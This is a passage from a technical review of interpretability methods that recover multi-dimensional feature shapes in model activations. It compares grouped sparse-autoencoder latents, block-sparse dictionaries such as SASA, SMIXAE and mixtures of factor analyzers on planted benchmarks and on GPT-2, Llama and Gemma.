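Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to their synthetic mixtures of 48 shapes. When they sorted the latents by planted shape, the strong couplings formed blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, as expected if each group of latents represents one shape. The blocks were clearest at budgets of about 8 to 16 active latents. They were faint at lower budgets, and at higher budgets the block for a single shape split into pieces.

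In the plots, decoding the recovered groups produced recognisable versions of all eight types of shape. A benchmark could use the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the groups match the shapes. The index compares two ways of dividing the same items, and is close to 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* reports scores for two other grouping methods. Both use firing statistics, and one uses partial correlation, which makes it similar in approach to the Ising model. The SAE was allowed 12 active latents for four active factors, within the range where Bhalla and colleagues saw the clearest blocks. The table gives the mean R² per factor, first for factors that switch on independently, then for factors that tend to appear together.

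| Method | Independent factors | Correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Dictionary trained with blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

On independent factors, grouping atoms by partial correlation closes about 70% of the gap between single atoms and a dictionary trained with blocks. Some of this gain comes from letting several atoms represent a factor. This also explains why the groups can exceed the 0.53 that Fel and colleagues report for a TopK SAE limited to a few well-chosen atoms per factor.

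The correlated data are a better guide to how grouping would work on real activations. On these data, ValuePCA loses most of its advantage over single atoms, probably because it merges factors that often appear together. Partial correlation loses much less, which is good evidence that a grouping method should account for the other latents. With only independent factors in the benchmark, the two methods would have looked almost equally good.

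### Results in Llama 3.1 8B

Before running the Ising method on a whole language-model SAE, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on a small set of latents with known labels. They took the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature) and checked whether each measure grouped latents from the same concept. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the concepts most clearly. Pointwise mutual information separated them less clearly than these two. Cosine similarity between atoms and correlation between the sizes of latents failed to separate them.

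Nine latents are not many, and the way they were chosen may have made them easier to group. The three most relevant latents for a concept probably each cover a large part of its shape, which makes them likely to fire together. Conditional co-activation cannot distinguish tiles that exclude each other from unrelated latents that rarely fire together, so its success suggests that these latents overlapped. The method also takes much less computation than an Ising model, because it only requires counting.

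The full search used a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 19 with a budget of 64. It found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, all of which Bhalla and colleagues had identified using labelled data. This agreement is a useful check, but temperature and political bias each vary along a single scale, so recovering them is a weaker test than recovering a circle or a sphere.

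The search also found a group related to uncertainty in scientific text, which seems to encode degrees of measurement error and imprecision. Nobody had labelled this concept beforehand, so the evidence is how the decoded points look and which text activates the latents. Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether changing an activation along this shape changes the model's output, as they did for several of the known shapes. They present the finding as a way to generate hypotheses, which seems right. Readers also can't tell from plots of selected groups how many of the other groups were meaningless.

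*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* describes an attempt, made before the switch to blocks, to find shapes in SAEs for vision models using correlations and Ising-style couplings. This attempt had little success.

### Latents that belong to two shapes

All the clustering algorithms described above put each latent in exactly one group. If a latent fires both at the cold end of a temperature curve and around January on a month circle, the group for one of these shapes will be missing that latent, and the group that includes it will also contain stray points from the other shape. Bhalla and colleagues consider these mixed-role latents the main reason post hoc grouping is unreliable. In its account of the work, Goodfire doubts that grouping is the most efficient way to find shapes.

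In a graph of atom directions, a single shared atom can merge two circles. Suppose each circle has eight tiles, the two planes are perpendicular, and one extra atom points halfway between a tile of the first circle and a tile of the second. Its cosine with both tiles is 0.71, the same as between neighbouring tiles, so any threshold that removes its links to the circles also breaks up both circles. With 24 tiles per circle, the cosine between neighbours is 0.97, and a threshold between the two values would separate the circles. The right threshold therefore depends on how finely the SAE has tiled each shape, which can vary within a single dictionary.

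### Choosing the number of groups

Every method has a setting that affects how many groups it finds. Engels and colleagues had to choose the number of groups directly for GPT-2. For Mistral 7B, a low threshold put all the latents in one cluster and a high one separated nearly all of them, but the weekday cluster remained over a fairly wide range in between. The number of neighbours per atom made little difference to that cluster, though it could matter for a diluted shape. If 24 atoms form eight tight clumps of three around a circle, the two nearest neighbours of every atom are in its own clump, and the method returns eight clusters instead of one.

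*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports that the number of clusters in such graphs varies widely, usually with a few large ones and many tiny ones. The subspaces they span still did significantly better than other baselines in its tests. But the study discards clusters of three latents or fewer, on the grounds that the information it tests for probably needs more than three dimensions. In a benchmark with planted circles, the same filter would discard a circle that the SAE had captured with three latents, the fewest an ordinary SAE can use to capture one.

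### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of couplings grows with the square of the number of latents. The synthetic SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues have 512 latents and about 131,000 pairs, while their Llama SAE has about 537 million pairs. Storing that many couplings takes only a few gigabytes, but fitting them takes far more computation, and the fit has to be repeated for each penalty strength.

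The amount of data needed may be a bigger obstacle than the computation. With a budget of 64, an average latent in the Llama SAE fires on one token in 512. Two unrelated latents would then fire together on about one token in 262,000, or roughly four times in a million tokens. Even if every latent were independent, about 12 million pairs would never fire together in a sample of that size, and tiles that do exclude each other would be hard to distinguish from these pairs. Latents for a rare concept fire less often still. The Ising method therefore probably depends mostly on positive couplings when applied to real activations, so its ability to find clean tilings in synthetic data may not carry over.

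*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a measure that takes less compute, the mutual information between the on-off patterns of two latents, normalised by how unpredictable each pattern is. The paper keeps the strongest 1% of pairs, clusters the resulting graph and drops clusters with fewer than four latents, leaving 814 clusters. In principle, mutual information detects exclusion as well as joint firing, but exclusion between rare latents gives a very weak signal. In the eight-tile example, two tiles that exclude each other score 0.002. If the tiles overlap so that two neighbours fire at every point, neighbours score 0.29. Keeping only the top 1% of pairs could therefore easily lose the tiles that don't overlap.

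## Dictionaries built from blocks of directions

Post hoc grouping starts from an SAE that has already spread each shape over many atoms. A block dictionary avoids this by fixing the groups before training. Its atoms come in blocks of, say, four, and the encoder either uses a whole block or drops it, so one block can span the plane of a circle. Fel and colleagues call their versions block-sparse featurizers, and Dalili and Mahdavi call theirs a Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA). *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) uses the similar name "group-sparse autoencoder" differently, for an SAE with single atoms where the groups are pairs of matching inputs, such as an image and its caption.

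### Why whole blocks suit a sum of shapes

In an additive mixture of manifolds, only a few factors are active at once, but each active factor can be anywhere on its manifold. A dictionary should therefore limit the number of active factors without restricting the position on each one. An ordinary SAE can't separate the two, because each coordinate of a position uses another active latent. Fel and colleagues see tiling as the predictable result of counting latents rather than factors.

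A block dictionary counts each active factor once, no matter where the point lies on the factor's shape. This requires the coordinates in a block to switch on together. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains that if the coordinates could switch on separately, the block would be a set of one-dimensional features, and its norm would no longer measure whether a single feature is present.

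Fel and colleagues derive the rule of counting active blocks from a probabilistic model. Each factor g lies in a subspace of dimension b. The rows of D_g are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, and z_g holds the b coordinates, so the factor contributes z_gD_g. The derivation uses a "spike-and-slab" prior:

1. With probability 1 − p, a block is off and z_g is exactly zero (the spike). With probability p, it is on and z_g is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R (the slab).
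2. The activation x is the sum of the contributions plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. The negative log-likelihood is therefore ‖x − zD‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant.
3. Switching a block on changes its term in the negative log prior from −log(1 − p) to −log p + log V, where V is the volume of the ball. The increase is log[V(1 − p)/p], wherever in the ball z_g lies.
4. Adding the two parts and multiplying by σ² shows that the most probable z minimises

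½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log[V(1 − p)/p]

With four of 128 factors active, (1 − p)/p is 31, so λ is about 4.6σ² for a unit circle. As the noise shrinks to zero, the best z becomes the one that reconstructs x exactly with the fewest blocks.

The formula is a poor guide to how large a block should be. Fel and colleagues say that λ grows with b, so extra dimensions are worthwhile only if they improve the reconstruction enough, but whether λ grows depends on the units of the activations. For R = 1, the volume rises from 3.1 in two dimensions to 4.9 in four, while for R = 0.5 it falls from 0.79 to 0.31. Halving every activation could therefore change the preferred block size, even though the features are the same. The units matter because the prior combines the probability that a block is exactly zero with a probability density.

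The penalty should depend on a block's coordinates z_g only through their norm ‖z_g‖. Rotating the subspace's axes and the coordinates together does not change the block's contribution, so it should not change the penalty either. Any two coordinate vectors of the same length are rotations of each other, so they must have the same penalty. The L1 penalty does not meet this requirement, because it is 1 for a point on the unit circle that lies on an axis and 1.41 for a point halfway between two axes.

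Finding the exact best set of blocks is impractical, so encoders approximate it in practice. Choosing four of 128 blocks gives 10.7 million combinations for each activation, and the problem is NP-hard in general.

### Four block encoders

The table compares SASA with the three featurizers of Fel and colleagues. Here W and E are encoder matrices, c is a bias and D is the dictionary.

| | Latents before selection | Blocks that stay active | Constraint on the atoms | Extra penalty |
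|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | xW + c | The k with the largest norms | Squared lengths in a block sum to at most 1 | None |
| Grassmannian | γxDᵀ | The k with the largest norms | Perpendicular and of length 1 within a block | None |
| Group lasso | xW + c | Those with a norm above a learned threshold | None stated | λ times the sum of the block norms |
| SASA | Ex | The s with the largest norms | Length 1 | λ times the sum of the nuclear norms of D_gE_g |

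All four minimise squared reconstruction error. They allow negative latents, because a ReLU would restrict a two-dimensional block to a quarter of its plane. With blocks of one atom, the vanilla version is a TopK SAE with signed latents. Fel and colleagues use this SAE as their baseline.

The Grassmannian version has no separate encoder. Its latents are the projection of the activation onto each block, multiplied by a learned number γ that all blocks share. Every 20 steps, training uses QR decomposition to make the atoms perpendicular again. If a Grassmannian dictionary has learned every subspace in the planted data of Fel and colleagues, then, ignoring γ, a three-dimensional block whose factor is absent still picks up 4 × 3/128 of a factor's variance on average, giving it a norm of about 0.3. The block for an active circle or sphere has a norm of about 1, so the dictionary usually selects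 it. But a point on an active segment can lie close to zero, and an inactive block can then easily outrank the segment's block.

The group lasso version multiplies each block by max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0), where θ is the block's threshold. With θ = 1, a block of norm 5 shrinks to norm 4 and a block of norm 0.9 becomes zero. Shrinking a block preserves the angle on a circle but reduces the radius. The number of active blocks can vary between inputs, unlike with any of the fixed budgets.

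SASA is close to the vanilla version, except for its nuclear norm penalty. The matrix D_gE_g maps an activation to the block's contribution, and its nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values. Penalising this sum works like an L1 penalty on the block's dimensions, because it pushes weak ones towards zero. A block of width six can then hold a circle using only two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi note that ordinary weight decay on the encoder and decoder produces the same penalty.

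### SASA's recovery theorem

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA's objective favours one block per feature in an idealised setting. The data are points distributed uniformly over a sphere of radius t in a subspace of dimension d, where d is at least 2 (for d = 2, the sphere is a circle). Blocks have width d or more, one block fires per input, and the penalty weight λ lies between 0 and t²/d. Every dictionary with the lowest possible expected loss then sends almost every point to the same block, and the map D_gE_g of that block is

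(1 − λd/(2t²)) × projection onto the feature's subspace

The dictionary therefore recovers the subspace exactly and shrinks the shape slightly.

The proof uses the fact that the penalty depends on a block's matrices, not on how many points use the block. On a unit circle with λ = 0.1, one block shrinks the points by 10%, which gives a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, or 0.19 in total. If two blocks with this same map each covered half of the circle, the error would stay the same but the penalty would double, for a total of 0.37. The proof shows that no other way of dividing the circle gives a total below 0.19.

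This argument holds only with the penalty. Without it, two vanilla blocks can span the same plane, divide the circle between them and reconstruct it perfectly, so the reconstruction loss is no lower when a single block captures the whole circle. The Grassmannian version can't split a circle this way, because two blocks with the same span have the same norm on every input. It can still assign nearly perpendicular parts of a shape to different blocks, as the rerun in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* showed.

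The theorem does not cover sums of features. An encoder would have to pick the right blocks from an activation in which several features overlap, and Dalili and Mahdavi leave proving that it can to future work. The classical guarantee mentioned earlier covers an iterative algorithm that is given the dictionary, whereas SASA learns its dictionary and selects blocks in one pass. The theorem also describes the global minimum, which training may not reach, and it assumes a uniformly covered sphere, which excludes shapes such as helices.

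Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that estimating a subspace can take fewer activations than learning a tiling. Their formula for the subspace gives a sufficient sample of

128d² log(2D/δ) t²/ε²

where D is the dimension of the activation space, ε the allowed error and δ the allowed chance of failure. For a circle in 768 dimensions, with an error of 10% of the radius and 95% confidence, this is about 530,000 points. For a tiling with 16 atoms, their lower bound on the number of points needed for every atom to receive at least one is only 86. The first figure is extremely loose, however, because any two noiseless points in different directions determine the plane exactly. The argument is sound in this simple model, especially for large subspaces, but the formula says little about how many activations a real dictionary needs.

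### SASA on planted features

Dalili and Mahdavi first tested SASA on the single circle, sphere and helix described earlier. In each test, one block of width four responded across the whole shape and had the expected effective rank, which is 2 for the circle and 3 for the sphere and helix. These tests are close to the setting of the theorem.

Their flat features are a harder test because each activation contains the sum of four of them. The table gives the share of each feature's variance that the dictionaries explained within its subspace.

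| Dictionary | Active latents | 1 dimension | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| SASA, blocks of 16 | 64 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |
| SASA, blocks of 8 | 32 | 91.6% | 96.0% | 97.6% | 84.1% | 83.0% |

With blocks of 16, SASA did better than TopK on all features except the one-dimensional ones. A single block nearly always spanned a feature, and even 16-dimensional features needed only 1.2 blocks on average. With blocks of eight, SASA was clearly ahead only on the largest features, because of the shortage of active blocks noted earlier.

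The settings for the blocks of 16 were nearly ideal for the data. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms contains exactly 256 such blocks, one for each planted feature, and the number of active blocks equals the number of active features, which is four. Dalili and Mahdavi switched off the nuclear norm for these runs, so the results show what block selection can do but don't test the theorem.

They tested the nuclear norm penalty separately on 128 features of one to eight dimensions, eight of them active at a time, using 128 blocks of width ten. They defined a block's effective rank as the number of largest singular values of D_gE_g needed to reach 90% of the sum of all the squared singular values. The penalty reduced the effective rank from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features and from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones, while the explained variance fell from 98.3% to 97.2%. The penalty therefore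 removes mostly unnecessary dimensions, but blocks for one-dimensional features still used about four, so a user could not infer a feature's dimension from the rank of its block at this penalty strength.

### The head-to-head benchmark and its fairness

On the planted mixture of 128 factors, Fel and colleagues report a mean per-block R² of 0.93 to 0.97 for their three featurizers, 0.53 for the TopK SAE and 0.99 for the oracle that knows the active subspaces. (Two other designs with multi-dimensional units, a mixture model and an expert model, scored 0.38 and 0.71 as published.)

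The block dictionaries are near the limit that overlap between factors sets for a one-pass encoder. The earlier limit of 0.96 applies to blocks that exactly match their factors. The limit is about 0.93 for Grassmannian blocks that all have three dimensions, and about 0.91 for blocks of four. A vanilla encoder can learn to ignore directions that a block's factor doesn't use. This may be why it did best with blocks of four, even though no planted shape spans more than three dimensions.

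The SAE's mean of 0.53 probably averages high scores on straight factors with much lower scores on curved ones. Half of the factors are segments, and one signed atom can represent a segment perfectly. If the SAE scored 0.9 on the segments, its average on the curved shapes would be 0.16.

Fel and colleagues designed the method, the data and the scoring rule, and the noiseless data satisfy every assumption behind the method. They defend this setup by saying that the benchmark is meant to test whether block sparsity is the right prior for such data. That is reasonable for such a narrow question, but we can't tell from the scores how the methods would rank on activations that break the assumptions.

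Choosing the settings by sweep also helps the block dictionaries, since the best vanilla setting used the true number of active factors. The SAE had a sweep too, so the procedure was fair, but a more realistic test would choose each method's settings without using the ground truth and then score the result.

The biggest question is how to score the SAE. Fel and colleagues argue that one atom per embedding dimension, an average of 1.85 per factor, gives each factor exactly the space it requires. That makes the score a fair test of whether the SAE captures a factor's subspace, but a poor measure of how much of a shape someone could recover from the SAE. An SAE that tiles a circle, for example, needs more than two atoms to cover it.

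Grouping the SAE's latents makes the gap much smaller. In the rerun described earlier, grouping by partial correlation left the SAE only 0.12 behind the block dictionary on independent factors and 0.18 behind on correlated ones. The rerun covers only the Grassmannian version, so its lower scores may not apply to the other two versions. Block dictionaries still did better in every comparison and need no grouping step. But the difference between 0.53 and 0.95 overstates their advantage for someone willing to group latents.

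Good scores on planted data also don't guarantee that each block learns one concept in a real network. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) shows a vanilla block that responds to unrelated regions of images, and proposes using labelled objects during training to connect related regions to the same block. The example was chosen to illustrate the paper's method, so it shows that a block can mix concepts but not how often this happens.

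### Blocks in GPT-2

Fel and colleagues trained their featurizers on vision and image-generation models. They suspect that block sparsity would not directly suit language or video, and say that other structures, such as hierarchical, temporal or overlapping ones, need a different kind of unit. Dalili and Mahdavi applied SASA to language models, where it kept related values together better than SAEs did but reconstructed activations less well.

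Dalili and Mahdavi mainly measure absorption. For example, a latent might fire on words that begin with S but not on "snake", because a separate snake latent already carries that information. The snake latent has then absorbed part of the first-letter feature. They measured absorption for first letters and for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, colours and countries. They also replaced GPT-2's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions and measured how much of GPT-2's ability to predict the next token remained, where 100% means no loss. Each dictionary in the table has 24,576 atoms and 120 active latents, which for SASA means 20 blocks of six.

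| | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction preserved | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Mean first-letter absorption | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Mean concept-family absorption | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

SASA roughly halves absorption, but it loses about three times as much predictive ability as TopK (1.3% against 0.4%). Its blocks are also slightly harder to describe, perhaps because one block covers several related values. But BatchTopK had less first-letter absorption than SASA with 60 active latents, and so did TopK at twice the dictionary size with 60 or 120 active latents.

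Part of SASA's advantage may come from reconstructing less accurately, since SAEs with fewer active latents also often had lower absorption in these experiments. A sweep of smaller dictionaries, with 12,288 atoms, allows a comparison at nearly equal reconstruction accuracy. In the table, ± gives the standard deviation over six seeds. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses at most six of the dictionary's latents to tell which member of a family is present, such as which weekday.

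| Dictionary | Active latents | Prediction preserved | Concept-family absorption | Member identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | 120 | 98.5% | 25.5% ± 5.0% | 78.2% |
| TopK | 30 | 98.7% | 46.8% ± 10.0% | 51.6% |
| BatchTopK | 30 | 98.8% | 37.3% ± 5.7% | 48.5% |
| Matryoshka | 30 | 98.7% | 26.5% ± 13.0% | 52.7% |

In this comparison, SASA still does better than TopK and BatchTopK, but its absorption is about the same as the Matryoshka SAE's. It also needs four times as many active latents to reach this level of reconstruction.

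The large lead in identifying members is weaker evidence that blocks recover position than it appears, because the selection rule favours them. A latent is eligible only if it fires on at least half of a family's examples. Seven latents that each fire on one weekday would identify the day perfectly, but none would be eligible. The test therefore shows that SASA keeps position within one compact unit, but it is weak evidence of how much position information the SAEs contain. The concept-family absorption score has a similar bias, because it treats a whole SASA block as one unit but each SAE latent as a separate one.

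A block can also hold more than one concept. One six-dimensional block in GPT-2 responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its space. A benchmark that had planted these as four separate factors would count the block as a merger. In Mistral 7B, by contrast, the months formed a complete ring within a single block.

### Choosing the block size without ground truth

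Block width affects all of these results. At a fixed total of 120 active latents, reducing SASA's block width from six to two raised concept-family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%. In the smaller dictionaries, the same change improved the preserved prediction from 98.5% to 99.0%, because the encoder could choose more blocks. But wider blocks always reconstruct better when the number of active blocks is fixed, so reconstruction alone can't identify the right width.

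Fel and colleagues use description length instead. They treat the dictionary as a compression scheme and count the bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy:

L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which k of the G blocks are active, out of C(G, k) possible choices. L(z) is the number of bits for the coordinates in those blocks, and L(r) is the number for the residual, which is what the reconstruction missed. L(D) is the number of bits for the dictionary, shared over N activations. In the middle two terms, a direction with variance v takes ½ log₂(1 + v/δ) bits, where δ is the acceptable error, so a direction with variance 3δ takes one bit. Larger blocks reduce the residual but add coordinates to encode, so the total can have a minimum at a moderate block width.

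To choose the accuracy, they rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, more and more coarsely and passed them to fixed linear classifiers. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until the rounded activations explained less than about 80% of the original variance. Depth estimation required about 90%.

At the 80% level, the Grassmannian version produced its shortest descriptions when blocks had two to four dimensions, and the best block dimension decreased somewhat as the number of blocks grew. It beat its one-dimensional version at every dictionary size and budget in the sweep.

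Fel and colleagues attribute much of the saving to the first term. Naming 16 of 4,096 blocks takes about 148 bits, while naming the same 48 atoms individually, out of 12,288, takes about 449. But their plots compare widths at the same G and k, where the first term is the same for every width and the one-dimensional dictionary has fewer atoms and fewer active latents. The budgets also stop at 64, so 64 blocks of three are never compared with an SAE that has the same 192 active latents. The one-dimensional Grassmannian version is also a weak SAE because it has no encoder of its own. The vanilla version has one, and its best width was between one and three, so in some settings single atoms were at least as good. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and trust the general direction more than any particular width.

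The second measure, stable rank, estimates how many dimensions a block uses after training. In its usual form, it is the total variance of the block's latents divided by their variance along the direction where they vary most. A block that uses one direction scores 1, and one that uses b directions equally scores b. On DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even when Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 dimensions. They conclude that the model's features have about three dimensions on average.

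The same study also measured effective rank, which it computed from the entropy of the variances and which gives more weight to the weaker directions. For 16-dimensional vanilla and Grassmannian blocks, the effective rank was 60–66% of the width, or about ten dimensions, but for group lasso blocks it was about 17%, or fewer than three. The figure of two to four therefore describes the dominant directions, and many vanilla and Grassmannian blocks also contain a long tail of weaker ones. The tail might be noise or leakage from other features, but it might also be part of the shape. In another vision model, for example, a block for curve orientation has several meaningful harmonics.

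Stable rank can understate how many dimensions a shape spans. It correctly gives 2 for a circle and 3 for an evenly covered sphere, but it gives 1.1 for the most stretched helix described earlier and 2.1 for the torus with R = 2 and r = 0.5, although both span three dimensions. Reducing the block size to match would lose the curve of the helix and flatten the torus. An average near three could also come from a mixture of straight features and blocks that have merged several concepts, so the distribution over blocks is more informative than the mean. Before using either measure on a real network, it makes sense to check that it returns the known dimensions of a planted mixture.

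## Mixture, expert and quadratic dictionaries

Besides blocks, recent dictionary designs replace single directions with small expert networks, Gaussian patches or quadratic functions. Each design builds in an assumption about the shapes of concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that such assumptions determine which concepts an SAE can find. SAEs miss concepts when their design doesn't allow for concepts of different dimensions, or for concepts that no flat boundary separates from the rest. Fel and colleagues tested two of these newer designs on their planted mixture of 128 factors, and both did much worse than block dictionaries until they were modified.

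### SMIXAE: experts with small bottlenecks

Francel proposed SMIXAE in 2026 as a step towards finding manifolds in language models without labels. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the network processes an activation in five steps:

1. Multiply the activation by a matrix, add a bias and apply a LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones towards zero.
2. Cut the result into equal groups, one for each expert.
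3. Compress each group linearly into a bottleneck of b numbers.
4. Compare the norms of the bottlenecks across a whole batch of activations and keep only the largest.
5. Expand each surviving bottleneck with the expert's own matrix, then map the result back to activation space with a matrix that all experts share.

Decoding is linear, so each expert's output lies in a subspace of at most b dimensions, as in a block dictionary. The main differences from a block dictionary are the LeakyReLU and the selection across a batch.

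SMIXAE scored a per-block R² of 0.71 on the planted mixture, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for the block dictionaries. Fel and colleagues note that the SMIXAE paper had already reported a failure on this toy task. They then removed the LeakyReLU, so that the latents could take either sign freely, and selected experts separately for each activation. Together, these changes raised the score to 0.85.

Fel and colleagues justify the first change by the argument that non-negative latents reach only a wedge of each subspace. This applies less strictly to SMIXAE than to an SAE. If two units in an expert read the same coordinate t in opposite directions, the bottleneck can subtract one from the other:

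LeakyReLU(t) − LeakyReLU(−t) = (1 + c)t

Here c is the slope that the LeakyReLU applies to negative numbers. The result is a signed coordinate, so an expert with enough units can still cover a whole plane. With the LeakyReLU, this solution needs more units and is harder to learn.

The second change may have helped partly because every planted activation has exactly four active factors, which suits a fixed budget per activation. Fel and colleagues report only the joint effect of the two changes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

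Without the LeakyReLU, an expert's two encoding steps reduce to one affine map and its two decoding steps to one linear map. The repaired SMIXAE is then very close to a vanilla block dictionary written with extra matrices, so the remaining gap between 0.85 and 0.93 probably comes more from training or settings than from what the network can represent.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) is a much older statistical model that treats the data as a collection of flat Gaussian patches. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, apply it to language models. The model generates an activation by picking one component k, with probability πₖ, and then drawing

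x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The centroid μₖ sets the patch's position. The columns of Wₖ, called loadings, span the directions in which the patch extends, and z holds Gaussian coordinates along them. The term ε is noise, independent across the activation's entries. As with a block, rotating the loadings leaves the model unchanged, so only their span is meaningful.

Given an activation, the model computes a responsibility for each component, which is the probability that this component generated it:

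Rₖ(x) = πₖN(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼN(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

Here N is the Gaussian density and Cₖ is the patch's covariance, WₖWₖᵀ plus the noise covariance. The reconstruction is the average of the components' reconstructions, μₖ + Wₖẑₖ, weighted by their responsibilities, which always sum to one.

An MFA can do very well on one curved shape. Suppose it divides a unit circle into four equal arcs and fits each with a centroid and one loading. For arcs that extend an angle a to either side of their midpoint, the mean squared error is

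1/2 + sin(2a)/(4a) − (sin a / a)²

With a = π/4, the four patches explain 99.2% of the variance. Four SAE atoms explain 82%, and eight atoms, which use the same number of vectors as the four patches, explain 95%. Each patch preserves position along its arc, while a single atom gives the same reconstruction for points on either side of it.

The MFA still tiles the circle, though. A single component with two loadings, centred in the middle of the circle, would reconstruct every point, but its density would also fill the empty interior. When the noise is small, several thin patches along the curve fit the data better. Fitting an MFA with spare components therefore favours splitting a curved shape, even without a sparsity penalty.

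### Why an average cannot equal a sum

The MFA scored only 0.38 on the planted mixture. Fel and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that a single component generates each activation. The problem occurs even with just two circles in perpendicular planes.

Let circle A lie in the first two dimensions of a four-dimensional space and circle B in the last two. If both are active at angle zero, the activation is

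x = (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 1, 0)

Suppose the MFA has learned a perfect component for each circle, centred at the origin and spanning the correct plane. Ignoring noise, A's component reconstructs (1, 0, 0, 0) and B's reconstructs (0, 0, 1, 0). If A's responsibility is w, the MFA returns

w(1, 0, 0, 0) + (1 − w)(0, 0, 1, 0) = (w, 0, 1 − w, 0)

A correct answer requires both weights to be 1, but the weights must sum to 1. The two circles explain x equally well, so each gets a weight of one half. These weights represent uncertainty about which circle produced the activation, although both did. The output is (½, 0, ½, 0), which has the right direction but half the right length. Doubling the output would correct this case but give the wrong length when only circle A is active, because A's weight is then already close to 1.

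The same calculation works for any number of active factors. If s perpendicular factors of equal size are active and the MFA has learned all their subspaces, the R² for each factor depends only on how the weights are spread.

| Active factors | R² with all the weight on one factor | R² with equal weights | R² if the contributions are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
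| 4 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 1 |

With four active factors, the range is 0.25 to 0.44, which includes the measured score of 0.38, so the MFA could have learned nearly every subspace and still scored this badly. Its reconstruction of the whole activation levelled off at about 0.47, slightly above the range. That is possible because segments and disks vary in size from sample to sample, and an MFA can put more of its weight on the largest contribution.

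An MFA could avoid averaging by learning one component for each combination of factors. For the two circles, a single component with four loadings would reconstruct every sum but would merge the circles into one unit. The planted mixture would need 10.7 million such components.

### Adding the subspaces instead

To test the quality of the learned subspaces, Fel and colleagues discarded the responsibilities and used the loadings as a block dictionary. For each activation, they picked the few subspaces that fit it best and fit them jointly by least squares. In the two-circle example, this recovers both contributions exactly. On the planted mixture, it raised the score from 0.38 to 0.88.

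This is good evidence that decoding caused most of the failure. The MFA can learn the subspaces despite its wrong assumption, probably because the factors are independent and randomly oriented. The other three contributions in a sample then look much like noise spread over all directions, so the loadings pick up the factor that the component's samples share. If two factors usually appeared together, their directions would probably end up in the same component.

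However, the 0.88 isn't directly comparable with the block dictionaries' scores, because the repaired MFA, like the oracle, has the advantage of solving a least-squares problem for each activation. Some of the improvement may also come from further training, since Fel and colleagues describe a short fine-tuning stage with block selection as an optional part of the repair. They call the additive decoding a heuristic because it contradicts the model that produced the subspaces, and they suggest developing a factor analyzer that allows several factors at once.

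Their data also have no separate clusters for an MFA's centroids to capture, because all planted factors have mean zero and the activations have no offset. Real activations do seem to have such clusters.

### What the mixture finds in language models

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Each had between 1,000 and 32,000 components, with ten loadings per component, and training used 100 million activations. They initialised the centroids with K-means clustering.

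Some components were narrow, such as one that covered the token "National" and whose loadings separated the contexts in which the word appears. Others were broad, such as a region for films whose loadings separated genres. Adding components made the regions narrower in Gemma, but most regions in Llama stayed broad even with 32,000 components. A language model labelled the regions from sampled text, and the researchers compared its labels with those of graduate students.

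The MFA also did well on localization tests, which measure whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a given variable. On five of eight tasks across the two models, it beat Desiderata-Based Masking, a strong supervised method. It often steered the models better than SAEs did.

These results don't contradict the score of 0.38, because a region can be useful without corresponding to one factor. The centroid for "National" can contain the sum of everything that usually accompanies the word, and its ten loadings can mix several factors that vary around it. Shafran and colleagues also find that broad concepts such as emotions span several neighbouring components. A benchmark that expects one unit per shape would count this as splitting, even if the components together described the shape accurately.

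### Bilinear autoencoders

A circle centred on the origin has a simple quadratic equation. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span its plane, every point x on a unit circle satisfies

(v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² = 1

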